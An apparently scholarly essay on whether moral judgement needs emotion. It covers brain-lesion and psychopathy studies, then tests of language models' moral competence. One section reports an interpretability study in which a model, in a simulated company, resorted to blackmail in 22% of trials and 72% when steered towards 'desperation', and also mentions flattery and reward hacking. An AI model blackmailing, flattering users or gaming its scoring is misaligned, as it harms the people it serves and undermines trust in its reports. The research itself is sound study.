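The neurologist Antonio Damasio based his somatic marker hypothesis on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the lower middle of the forehead. One patient, whom he called Elliot, remained highly intelligent after surgery for a tumour but made ruinous decisions and described his own misfortunes without distress. Damasio proposed that experience links options with bodily changes, such as a faster pulse or a tightening stomach. When an option comes up again, the bodily change marks it as good or bad before the person reasons about it.

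He and Antoine Bechara, with other colleagues, tested the idea with a card game. Two of the four decks pay $100 a card but carry large fines, so ten cards lose $250 on average. The other two pay $50 a card but carry smaller fines, so ten cards gain $250 on average. In their 1997 results, healthy players began to sweat slightly when they were about to draw from a bad deck, and started to avoid it, before they could say what was wrong with it. Patients with ventromedial damage did not sweat in anticipation and kept choosing the bad decks, some even after working out which decks were bad.

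Later results weakened the case. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more closely and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better. The same year, Helen Heims and colleagues reported that patients with pure autonomic failure, whose nervous systems largely fail to produce these bodily changes, had no particular trouble with the game. Damasio had allowed for something like this, since he thought the brain could also simulate a bodily change without producing it. But if a simulated change is enough, the argument that a judge needs a living body is weaker.

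The most relevant evidence on moral judgement comes from Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues. In 2007 they gave a set of dilemmas to six patients with ventromedial damage. Losing much of their emotional response had made these patients more willing than other people to sacrifice one person at close quarters to save others, as in the footbridge case, or the case of a mother who must smother her crying baby to keep soldiers from finding a whole group in hiding. They judged the remaining cases much as other people did, including those where nearly everyone condemns a selfish harm.

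The damage doesn't simply reduce emotion, though. In another study, Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that such patients were more likely than others to reject an unfair share of money in a bargaining game, which looks like anger. In 2010 Young and colleagues found that such patients also had a deficit in ordinary moral judgement, as they were unusually lenient about attempted harm, such as a failed poisoning.

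The age at which the damage occurs may matter. People who suffer it as adults can usually still explain what is right and wrong, even if they behave badly. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered it before they were sixteen months old and who reasoned about moral problems like young children, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment. Two patients are very few, but the contrast suggests that emotion is more important for acquiring moral judgement than for exercising it, which would fit the theory that moral learning stores values from past rewards and punishments. A network that learned from the writings of people with normal emotions might then benefit indirectly from their feelings.

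Psychopaths, who show little guilt or sympathy, seem to offer a cleaner test. In 1995 James Blair asked psychopathic offenders about moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people think hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but talking would not. The psychopathic offenders failed to draw this distinction, and many philosophers took the result to support sentimentalism. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tested 109 prisoners and got a different result. They told the prisoners how many of the listed acts most people would consider wrong even without a rule, so the prisoners had no reason to condemn everything to impress the researchers. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they sorted the acts. Maaike Cima and colleagues had already reported in 2010 that psychopaths judged trolley cases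 much as other people did, and concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

A sentimentalist can say that a psychopath who sorts the acts correctly is only reporting what other people call wrong. Véliz argues this, and adds that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, so the underlying problem may be a lack of feeling. Semler suggests that psychopaths may simply be bad moral agents, who understand morality and ignore it, or that their problem may be poor self-control. She also discusses Elisa Aaltola, who argues that psychopaths are good at working out what others feel but don't share it, while autistic people share others' feelings but have difficulty working them out. Aaltola infers that moral agency requires sharing feelings. This inference is shaky, because psychopaths differ from other people in many other ways.

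The disagreement is hard to resolve by testing psychopaths further, because both sides expect psychopaths to give the right answers but differ over whether to call those answers judgements. The same disagreement will arise over a machine that gives the right answers.

Several early experiments seemed to show that a disgusting smell or a dirty desk made people's moral verdicts harsher. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the available studies in 2015 and found a very small effect, which disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. So emotion unrelated to the case appears to have little effect on verdicts. Emotion about the case itself may still affect them a great deal, but none of the patients and prisoners discussed above lacked feeling altogether, and nobody has been able to observe moral judgement in a person who did.

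### Emotion concepts in a language model

The human evidence concerns what emotions do, such as marking an option as bad or making a person hesitate. It can't separate these effects from how emotions feel, because in people the two occur together. In a machine, one might occur without the other. In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for states in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that have some of the effects of emotions.

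The study belongs to interpretability research, which examines the numbers inside a network to find out what they represent. As a language model processes a text, each token produces long lists of numbers called activations. A concept often corresponds to a direction in these numbers. One common way to find the direction is to average the activations for texts that involve the concept, average them for texts that don't, and subtract:

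$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{desperate}} - \bar{h}_{\text{other}}$$

Take a toy network with only two activations. If they average (3, 1) over texts about desperate people and (1, 1) over other texts, then $v$ is (2, 0), and a high first number is a sign of desperation. To find out whether the model uses this information, a researcher can *steer* it by adding a multiple of $v$ while it works:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

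With $\alpha = 0.5$, activations of (1, 4) become (2, 4), and the model computes the rest of its answer from the altered numbers. A negative $\alpha$ shifts them in the opposite direction. If the answers change, the representation helps cause them and is not just a by-product.

Sofroniew and colleagues identified representations of 171 emotion concepts in a language model, including curiosity, frustration and desperation. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) summarise and then criticise the results in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* The representations followed the emotional tone of a conversation and predicted whether the model would flatter its user, resort to blackmail, or exploit a flaw in how a task is scored (reward hacking). In a simulated company, the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of trials when the researchers did not alter these representations. The rate rose to 72% when they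 strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and fell to 0% when they did the reverse.

The fall to zero is in some ways more informative than the rise to 72%. Strong steering may make any network behave strangely, so the rise might be poor evidence of how the model works without steering. But if reducing desperation and adding calm removes behaviour the model would otherwise have shown, these representations were probably already contributing to it. However, because both were changed at once, the added calm might have prevented the blackmail by itself.

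The researchers call these states "functional emotions", meaning patterns of perception and behaviour like those of a person influenced by an emotion. They do not claim that Claude feels anything, and they leave aside whether it is conscious. This kind of experiment could not answer that question, because if Véliz's moral zombies existed, a scientist could steer their desperation too and would get the same results as with a person.

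The psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross think that even "functional emotions" is too generous a term for what the model has. In their view, emotions have two functions, both of which a machine could in principle perform without a pulse, a face or conscious feelings. An emotion interprets a situation by relating it to a person's concerns, so the same event may frighten one person and excite another. It also temporarily reorganises how the person's mind works. In a frightened person, attention narrows to the threat, decisions speed up and memory favours whatever is alarming.

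They give the model partial credit for interpretation. But they point out that brain imaging has not found a consistent pattern for each human emotion. Fear, for example, looks different in different people, and in the same person on different occasions. They therefore think a single, stable direction for desperation looks more like the *concept* of desperation, which a model needs to write about desperate people, than like the state itself. This objection has some force, because a model continuing a story about a cornered clerk has to represent his desperation, and steering may just make the model write its own part as a desperate character's. But having the concept of desperation doesn't usually make a person more likely to blackmail anyone, so a representation that makes a model more likely to do so acts like the emotion in at least one respect.

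Goldenberg and Gross say that the model shows no reorganisation, meaning no narrowing of attention and no lasting change in how it weighs information, because every pass through the network has the same fixed structure. This is partly an inference from the design. The sequence of operations is fixed, but a language model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token affects the next step, are recalculated for every text. Researchers could measure whether desperation narrows them. The evidence that Goldenberg and Gross say would change their minds includes changes in attention, processing speed and the likelihood of different responses. A rise in blackmail from 22% to 72% is a large change in the likelihood of a response, though it doesn't show that anything lasted or spread through the system. Goldenberg and Gross also draw a comparison with groups of people, which can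 become collectively afraid, with everyone's attention on one threat, even though a group has no body of its own.

### Lazar's question about sentimentalism

Lazar asks whether a morally competent machine that feels nothing would be a counterexample to sentimentalism, or whether it would support sentimentalism if its moral judgements depended on circuits that work like emotions.

A machine that gave competent moral verdicts without having feelings would not count against sentimentalism about moral facts. If wrongness depends on what a suitable observer would disapprove of, a machine that had learned what such an observer disapproves of should be able to give the right verdicts. The machine is a bigger problem for Prinz's kind of sentimentalism, but its defenders can deny that the machine judges anything, as they do with the psychopath. No amount of competence could then refute them, but their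 theory would be less about what a judge can do and more about which states deserve the word "judgement".

They could also say that the machine learned its competence from people who felt guilt and anger and wrote accordingly, just as the blind woman learned about colour from people who could see. A competent judge that had never had access to the products of human emotion would be a stronger counterexample, but it is hard to imagine how anyone would train one.

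The emotion-like circuits would support sentimentalism only if moral verdicts depended on them. The blackmail result concerns conduct, and a model might blackmail someone yet still give the verdict that blackmail is wrong. Lazar distinguishes knowing which reasons favour an act from being disposed to act on them. A better experiment, comparable to the studies of ventromedial damage, would be to weaken the representations of guilt and compassion and check whether the model's verdict on the old man changed while its answers to factual questions stayed the same.

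If the verdict did change, a rationalist could point out that people usually write about wrongs in emotional language, so a network trained on their writing might link the two even if human moral judgement rested on reason alone. The result would be better evidence of how this model judges, and perhaps of how people write, than of what a moral judgement is. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* suggests that finding out why Claude displays something like emotion could help explain what emotions do for people. The Luo Lab at Stanford is more cautious and considers it debatable whether the emotional computations of a language model can teach us about those of a brain. Sentimentalists face a greater difficulty, since even a perfect match between model and brain would leave open whether the feeling helped produce the judgement.

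## What would count as evidence, and what agreement with people shows

Suppose a language model reads the orchard story and replies that the old man behaved admirably because he made a great sacrifice to keep his word. A reader can't tell from this reply whether the promise and the sacrifice produced it, or whether the model had only picked up that stories about old age, land and patience tend to end in praise, and that people who praise tend to mention sacrifice.

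Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, called this the facsimile problem in a February 2026 paper in Nature. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes the problem as structural, since nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer appears to express. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) puts more emphasis on the possibility that an imitator might lack stable commitments underneath its answers.

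### What the Nature paper asks for

Haas and colleagues argue that the usual tests measure moral performance and can't establish moral competence. The terms come from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, her use of it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, explain why inferring competence from performance is riskier with a machine. We usually explain a person's grammatical speech by her knowledge of the grammar, but a model that gives good moral answers may just be repeating answers from its training data.

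Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the paper, described its proposals to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. Language models have more or less memorised the internet, including the standard dilemmas and what people have said about them. May and his colleagues therefore want adversarial tests, with questions that no model has seen and that it can't answer just by predicting what the questioner wants to hear. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes a half-brother. This can happen if an infertile man's own father provides the sperm, because the man and the child he brings up then have the same genetic father. A description of such a case sounds like incest, but nobody has sex with a relative. A system that relies on the words would probably condemn it as incest, while a system that responds to the facts would need some other reason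 to object, such as what the family plans to tell the child.

Other tests are confirmatory, meaning they check for the pattern of answers a competent judge would give. The researcher writes a scenario with replaceable parts, some morally relevant and some not, and tries different combinations. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually not if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model's verdict should therefore change with the reason for the lie but not with the day. Many considerations bear on a case and affect one another, a difficulty Haas and colleagues call moral multidimensionality. Dancy's stolen library book would make a good test of this kind.

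The researchers also want to repeat each scenario in different wordings and formats, because these changes can alter a model's answers. In one study they cite, models gave substantially different, and sometimes opposite, answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

The remaining challenge is pluralism. For May, the problem is that morality varies between cultures and between areas of life. He thinks no clever test can solve this, and that it may take a global effort to write tests for particular cultures. Freire and colleagues are concerned that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable one of their own. Researchers would therefore need more than one answer key to address May's problem, and would also need to find out whether a model keeps to one perspective when nobody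 has told it which to take.

May doesn't believe that current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. Most published tests could not settle the question. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethics of language models. Of the 69, 52 compared the models' answers with a reference answer, such as a majority vote, and only 28 checked whether a model was consistent across similar cases or repeated questions. Sixty-six used a fixed set of cases, which may be in newer models' training data.

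### How much a right answer is worth

Bayes' rule, which the girl used to compare two rules about the pear tree, can also compare two explanations of a model's answers. Let $R$ be the hypothesis that the model responds to morally relevant reasons, and $I$ the hypothesis that it only imitates people who do. After some evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(R\mid E)}{P(I\mid E)}=\frac{P(R)}{P(I)}\times\frac{P(E\mid R)}{P(E\mid I)}.$$

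The last fraction measures the strength of the evidence. If a result is about equally likely under both hypotheses, it does little to favor either one, however impressive it looks. The numbers in the following example are invented.

If we start with a 20% probability that the model responds to reasons, the odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The model then gives the usual verdicts on familiar dilemmas such as the switch and the footbridge. A model that responds to reasons would do this with probability 0.95, and an imitator with probability 0.90, since the internet has many discussions of trolley problems. The new odds are 0.25 × 0.95/0.90, or about 0.264, a probability of about 21%.

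Next, the researchers write a new variant in which the familiar answer is wrong. The probability of getting it right is 0.85 for a model that responds to reasons and 0.20 for an imitator. If the model succeeds, the odds that it responds to reasons become 0.264 × 0.85/0.20, or about 1.12, which is a probability of about 53%. If it fails, the probability falls to about 5%.

Many familiar dilemmas can't replace one new one, because an imitator that has read about one has probably read about the others. Ten independent pieces of evidence of this strength would raise the original 20% to about 30%, but ten familiar dilemmas would raise it by less because they aren't independent. The new variant also loses its value if someone publishes it. If a later model had seen it in training, so that an imitator would pass with a probability of 0.80, success would raise the 21% only to about 22%.

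The 0.20 is the hardest number to justify. Nobody knows how well a very good imitator would do on a new case, since an enormous body of text contains cases similar to almost anything a researcher could invent. The two hypotheses are also extremes, and a model might respond to reasons about promises while only imitating what people say about incest. The result also depends on the starting point. A sceptic who began at 2% would end at about 8% after both successes. Someone who holds that a program by definition cannot have moral judgement would begin at zero and stay there whatever the model did.

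### Verdicts that match

The most direct way to make a program agree with people is to train it on their moral judgements. Jiang and colleagues did this with Delphi, a language model, using judgements collected from large numbers of people. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi did substantially better than general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and adjusted its answers to subtle changes of context. Delphi also inherited biases from the people who supplied the judgements. Jiang and colleagues recommended combining such models with systems that represent moral theories explicitly.

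Delphi is good evidence that ordinary moral verdicts are regular enough for a program to learn. It is weak evidence about the reasons behind those verdicts, because its developers trained it to agree with people, and a program could do that by imitation alone.

GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, had no such special training. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues compared its ratings of 464 scenarios from psychological studies with people's ratings. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. The average ratings had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean they lay exactly on a straight line. Some researchers began to suggest that models could stand in for human participants.

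Schröder and colleagues suspected that the model did well because its training data contained these scenarios, or others like them. They changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in each of 30 of the scenarios, so that the meaning changed but the text stayed similar. Then 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded acts on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets, ten times each. These are some of the average ratings by people and by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024:

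| Original act | Reworded act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats | To kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Paid debts before buying things for themselves | Before buying food for their children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |

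On the original acts, the models' correlations with people ranged from 0.97 to 0.99. On the reworded acts, they fell to 0.46 for GPT-3.5, 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.61 for Centaur and 0.64 for Meta's Llama 3.1. Centaur is a version of Llama that its developers trained on about ten million answers from psychological experiments to predict human behaviour. People's average rating of an act moved by 2.20 points after the rewording, but GPT-4o-mini's moved by only 0.42.

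Even without the rewording, the high correlations on the original 30 acts were less impressive than they looked, because people rated every act either clearly good or clearly bad. A program that gave all the good acts one score and all the bad acts another would have had a correlation of about 0.99 with the human averages. So on these acts, the models had shown little more than the ability to tell clearly good acts from clearly bad ones. A correlation is more informative when the cases include close calls, and the reworded acts included some.

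Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise from similar text and not from similar meaning. This describes GPT-4o-mini's answers well but is too strong a claim about language models in general. Llama's ratings moved nearly three times as far as GPT-4o-mini's, and on one of the study's measures Llama was not statistically significantly less sensitive than people. Such a large difference between two models of the same period suggests that sensitivity to meaning is a matter of degree. All four models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the method is still useful.

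They also cite a proof by van Rooij and colleagues that no feasible procedure could use observations alone to find a model that responds like a human to every possible input. If the proof is right, models will always disagree with people somewhere. But it doesn't rule out a model that agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other.

*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) measured agreement in roughly that way. Three newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4, were asked to identify the moral values in texts from news sites, forums and social networks. Nearly 700 people had supplied more than 250,000 labels, and they often disagreed. Skorski and Landowska modelled the disagreement and estimated how reliable each labeller was, instead of treating the majority as correct. The models typically ranked among the top quarter of the human labellers and missed moral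 content much less often than people did. This is stronger evidence of agreement than a correlation with averages. But the models were spotting moral language in other people's writing, and someone can do that well without being able to tell whether a promise still has to be kept.

Two judges can also agree on a verdict while explaining the conduct differently, which is the problem described in the title of *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026). If a model and a reader both admired the old man, but the model thought he wanted the land, their agreement would be a coincidence.

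### Passing for human

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral Turing test, which restricts the conversation to morality. The machine passes if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. Because a machine could fail this test by giving better answers than a person, they also proposed a comparative version, in which the judge decides whose answers are more moral and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

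Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) seem to have been the first to run either test systematically. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, they tried a simplified form of both on 286 American adults. The participants read ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why some act was or wasn't wrong. Five acts were moral wrongs, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. In each pair, a philosophy undergraduate had written one passage and GPT-4 had written the other. The researchers picked the best human passages from a class of 68 students but used GPT-4's first attempts.

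At first the participants did not know that a computer was involved, and only seven guessed. They rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous, but there was no reliable difference on compassion. The overall preference was consistent but modest, with a median of 1.4 on a scale where 10 would mean preferring GPT-4 every time.

The researchers then told participants that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked them to pick it out. The typical participant got about seven out of ten right, so GPT-4 failed the original test despite passing the comparative one. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4 by the quality of its answers. Word choice and length were cruder clues, each mentioned by 70% of participants. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'.

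Neither result is strong evidence about moral competence. A good imitator could easily write a sensible paragraph about armed robbery, and its style could still reveal the source. Participants couldn't reply to the writer, ask about a similar case or point out a mistake. The comparison was also with a few sentences by undergraduates, a low standard for moral wisdom.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and detection has become harder since, at least in general conversation. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges chatted in Finnish with either a person or a language model. The researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make it harder for the model to pass as a person. After 36 games, 17 final guesses were right, 16 were wrong and three judges were undecided. With so few games, the true rate could be somewhat above or below chance. The conversations weren't specifically about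 morality, so they don't show that a current model would pass Allen's test, but they are a reason not to predict that it would fail just because older models did.

### Advice that people prefer

Researchers have compared AI models with an expert as well as with undergraduates. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* describes two comparisons with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. In one, a team that included Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School used dilemmas that were not in GPT-4's training data, though many of Appiah's earlier columns were. University students, ethics experts and 100 people recruited online found no significant difference in value between GPT-4's advice and Appiah's. In the other, which Dillion and colleagues published in 2025, 900 people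 rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Schröder and colleagues describe the advantage as slight.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that people reading quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah thought about long and earnestly. The objection has some force, because difficult advice may be right but unwelcome. It applies less well to the first study, whose evaluators included experts. Terwiesch himself worried that a persuasive system can also persuade people that its ethical advice is good. A preference for a model's advice is therefore evidence that the model can write what people value, but only indirect evidence that it has found what matters in their problem.

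Terwiesch's comparison is more informative than tests on published trolley cases because it uses new dilemmas. He remarked that the model "had learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah". To do that on a problem Appiah has never discussed, the model has to work out which of his concerns apply, rather than just repeat his sentences. If it did this well enough on sufficiently unfamiliar problems, it would be hard to say how the imitation differed from moral reasoning.

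People's opinion of advice also depends on who they think wrote it. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5. Some scenarios had no moral content, some resembled the switch case, and others required harming someone up close, as in the footbridge case. New participants said whether they agreed with each answer and guessed whether a person or an AI had written it. They were paid a small amount for each correct guess. They guessed correctly 64% of the time with one version of GPT-3.5 and 71% with the other.

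Participants agreed more with the human answers about trivial matters but more with the AI answers about close-quarters harm. Yet they agreed less with answers they *believed* an AI had written, whoever had actually written them. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. That may be right, but they did not label the answers as human or AI, so participants could also have decided that a machine wrote an answer because they found it cold or foolish. Aharoni and colleagues mention another study in which moral advice influenced participants to a similar degree whether they were told it came from an AI or a person.

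Garcia and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rewrite one set of AI answers to make them shorter and add typing errors. On the close-quarters cases, correct identification fell below 60% but stayed above chance. Typing errors don't make a moral judgement more human in any sense that matters to the claim, so the result shows how heavily a Turing test can depend on the surface of the text. These models are long obsolete, and their detection rates don't describe current ones.

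The models, like the people, were more willing to sacrifice one person for several when the harm was impersonal. This agreement may not reflect shared moral intuition, and it is a clear example of the facsimile problem. The researchers took the scenarios from Greene's well-known experiments of the early 2000s, so a model could have learned the pattern from articles describing it.

### Evidence for each version of the claim

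Agreement with people is mainly evidence of whether a program can give the same verdicts they do. The other readings of the claim need different evidence. On every reading, the claim is that a program *cannot* do something, but one model's failure shows only that this model didn't do it. The more consistently a failure persists across very different designs and amounts of training, the more it supports the claim.

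| What a program supposedly cannot do | What would raise confidence in the claim | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same verdicts | All kinds of models disagree with people on new cases far more than people disagree with one another | On new cases, a model's disagreement stays within the human range |
| Use a similar process | Models reach the same verdicts but find different cases hard, make different errors and go through different steps | Models and people share errors and hard cases, and the model's internal steps match a well-tested theory of human judgement |
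| Respond to the same reasons | Verdicts follow the wording and ignore changes in what happened | In new stories, verdicts change when the old man stays for the inheritance, but not when pears become plums |
| Have the same felt experience | Strong independent support for a theory on which feeling requires a living body | Strong support for a theory on which the right organisation is enough, and a program that has it |
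| Move a reader | Readers who don't know the source stay unmoved by stories from every kind of program | Such readers are as moved by a program's stories as by good human ones |

Evidence about process has to come partly from inside the model. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), for example, examines 14 models to test whether components that change a moral answer respond to moral content or only to cue words. Such work could also provide evidence about reasons, because it might show that a correct verdict depends on an irrelevant word. But a different process needn't mean different reasons, since two people can respond to the same promise, one through a sudden feeling and the other through slow argument.

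### Whether anyone could test for feeling

A language model's statement that it had to stop at the line about the gate would be almost worthless as evidence of feeling, because the model learned to write such sentences from text by people who do feel things. A model without experience would print them about as readily as one with it, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1. A denial would be no better as evidence, because developers can train a model to deny having feelings.

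People can't observe one another's feelings directly either. But a reader who stops at the gate has a nervous system and a history of promises and losses like other readers', so they can reasonably infer that he feels something like what they would. This inference is much weaker for a machine that resembles them mainly in what it writes.

Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner have proposed testing an AI that has had no access to what people say about consciousness. If it still described an inner life, imitation would be a less likely explanation. The proposal is hard to apply to language models, because a developer would have to remove every trace of experience from the training text, including almost every story.

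The alternative is to rely on a theory of what produces experience. Freire and colleagues describe a list of indicators of consciousness that Patrick Butlin and others drew from several scientific theories. Global workspace theory, for example, links consciousness to a limited workspace that makes information available throughout a system, so researchers can check whether a program has something similar. Butlin's group concluded that current systems did not appear to be conscious but that future ones might have some of the indicators. In the philosopher John Searle's view, however, consciousness depends on the causal powers of biological mechanisms, so a program's organisation alone would not be enough.

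The test can therefore be no more convincing than the theory behind it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone gives global workspace theory a probability of 40% and thinks the program would feel nothing on every other theory. Even if she found a perfect workspace in the program, she should not put the probability that it feels above 40% unless the discovery also made the theory more credible. To go higher, she would need better evidence for the theory, which would have to come mostly from people and animals.

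Expert opinion on AI consciousness is unsettled. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, which Freire and colleagues cite, about 3% accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious, and 82% rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of a 1% chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2024, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. These are opinions, not measurements, and the philosophers gave theirs before ChatGPT existed.

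So the claim about felt experience can be tested only indirectly, and at present rather poorly. Even a successful test of consciousness would settle only part of it, because a program might have experiences and still feel nothing at the scene at the gate, as a teacher might after marking forty essays on the story.

### Whether people would pass

In Stanford's *Moral evaluations*, a set of class slides about the Nature paper, one student reasonably asks whether we could prove competence in human beings if we held them to the same standard. In the rewording experiment, people gave an average rating of +1.76 to someone who helped a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection. Some of them presumably misread the sentence, and others may have imagined that he wanted to go there. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) examines whether morally irrelevant details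 affect models' judgments, as psychologists did with people by seating them at dirty desks. People also repeat moral opinions that they have heard but never examined.

Researchers often treat careless answers from people and from models differently. Schröder and colleagues excluded 26 of their 400 human participants for failing an attention check, and Levine and colleagues had done much the same on a larger scale. This is reasonable, since a bored participant's answers reveal little about her moral views. But if researchers discard people's careless answers and keep all of a model's, the comparison favours people. Hardly anyone would count as morally competent if competence required giving the same verdict under every irrelevant change of wording.

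Defenders of the stricter tests can reply that the same answer may be stronger evidence from one source than from another. Suppose a woman who has never heard of trolley problems gives the usual verdicts. If imitation would produce those verdicts with probability 0.30, and responding to reasons would still produce them with probability 0.95, her answers favour reasons by about 3 to 1. For the model in the earlier example, the same answers favoured reasons by only 1.06 to 1. Similarly, a teacher who learns that one student saw the exam paper in advance gives that student's correct answers less weight. May makes the related point that psychologists designed the existing tests to expose human biases, and that models have weaknesses of their own.

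This justifies different tests for people and models, but not different standards of competence. An error that would count as a slip in a person shouldn't automatically count as proof that a model lacks competence. One way to tell the difference is to point out the change and ask again. A person who had misread "shave" as "shame" would correct her rating. Schröder and colleagues asked their models only for ratings, so their results don't show whether GPT-4o-mini would have corrected its own, or then got the next such case right.

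*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes to measure moral competence by structural conditions, before anyone decides which values a model ought to have. This requires no human baseline, so nobody has to choose whether to compare the model with an average person, a careful one or Appiah. But a model might satisfy the conditions while holding terrible values, as a consistently cruel person might. To find out whether the model shared people's intuitions about the old man, someone would still have to compare its answers with theirs.

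## Whether language models notice and weigh what matters

To form a judgement about the old man in the orchard story, a reader has to notice that he made a promise and that his grandchildren are growing up without him, decide how much each of these matters, and reach a verdict. Her verdicts on different cases should be consistent, and she should be able to explain them. Researchers have tested language models on each of these abilities, and a model that does well on one may do badly on another.

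### Noticing

Most tests use vignettes, which are short written descriptions of a moral situation. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that whoever writes a vignette, like the designers of the trolley and fishing models, has already picked out much of what matters. Vignette writers leave out the weather and the furniture, choose words such as "steal" that show what is at stake, and usually end with a choice between two acts. Readers then assume that whatever remains is relevant. Someone who lived next door to the old man would see a leaking gutter, a new tractor, a letter from his son and a great many pears, and nothing would mark the letter as important.

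Kilov and colleagues compared six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3) with non-philosophers. In the first experiment, models and people analysed twelve published vignettes. They listed the morally relevant features, gave them weights that added up to 100, explained why each feature mattered, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Then 590 people recruited online read the answers in pairs, without knowing who had written them, and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

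The researchers converted these choices into a score $\beta$ for each model, with the human answers fixed at 0:

$$P(\text{a rater prefers the model's answer to the human one}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta}}$$

GPT-4o did best at noticing, with a $\beta$ of 0.33, which corresponds to beating the human answer about 58% of the time. The models o1, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did significantly better than people. No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks.

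The second experiment used twelve new cases that avoided morally loaded words and hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, and professional philosophers answered them too. This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet's $\beta$ for noticing was −0.35, so its answer would beat the human answer about 41% of the time, compared with 53% in the first experiment. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 also did significantly worse than people at noticing, while the other three models did about as well as people. No model differed significantly from people at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. Kilov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests may overestimate models because the relevant features are already picked out for them.

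That may be right, but the experiment can't show that the irrelevant details caused the drop. The second set of cases was also new to the models, whereas the published vignettes may have been in their training data. To isolate the effect of the details, the researchers would have had to add them to the original twelve cases. They also compared each model's first answer to a case with the best of several human answers, rather than an average one.

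The raters are another weak point. On average, about 73% of them agreed with the majority about which answer was better. Eight people choosing at random would average about 64%, so the ratings were better than chance but noisy. The raters also didn't prefer the philosophers' answers to the other human ones. Philosophers may be no better at this than a thoughtful member of the public, or online raters may not be able to tell the difference.

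Lazar, who worked on that study, has since described a much larger one. His group generated over 4,000 cases and kept 1,000, covering different kinds of moral concern in settings from family life to public affairs. Models listed the morally relevant features of each case, first in a clean version and then with distractions. The distractions were irrelevant details, a surrounding chat transcript, or material from an earlier study of distractors. The two lists largely matched. Lazar says that noticing in written vignettes "basically seems solved" on this test, though he admits the test may be too easy. The distractions badly confused a very small model with half a billion parameters, so the test does detect some failures. He doesn't name the larger models.

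This result is better evidence about irrelevant details than the twelve-case study, because the same cases appear with and without those details. But it compares each model with itself, so a model that overlooked the grandchildren both times would look perfectly robust. Lazar also claims that models are better than people, including philosophers, at finding the relevant features of written vignettes. The smaller study doesn't support this for unfamiliar cases, where no model did significantly better than people, and his account of the larger one gives no human scores.

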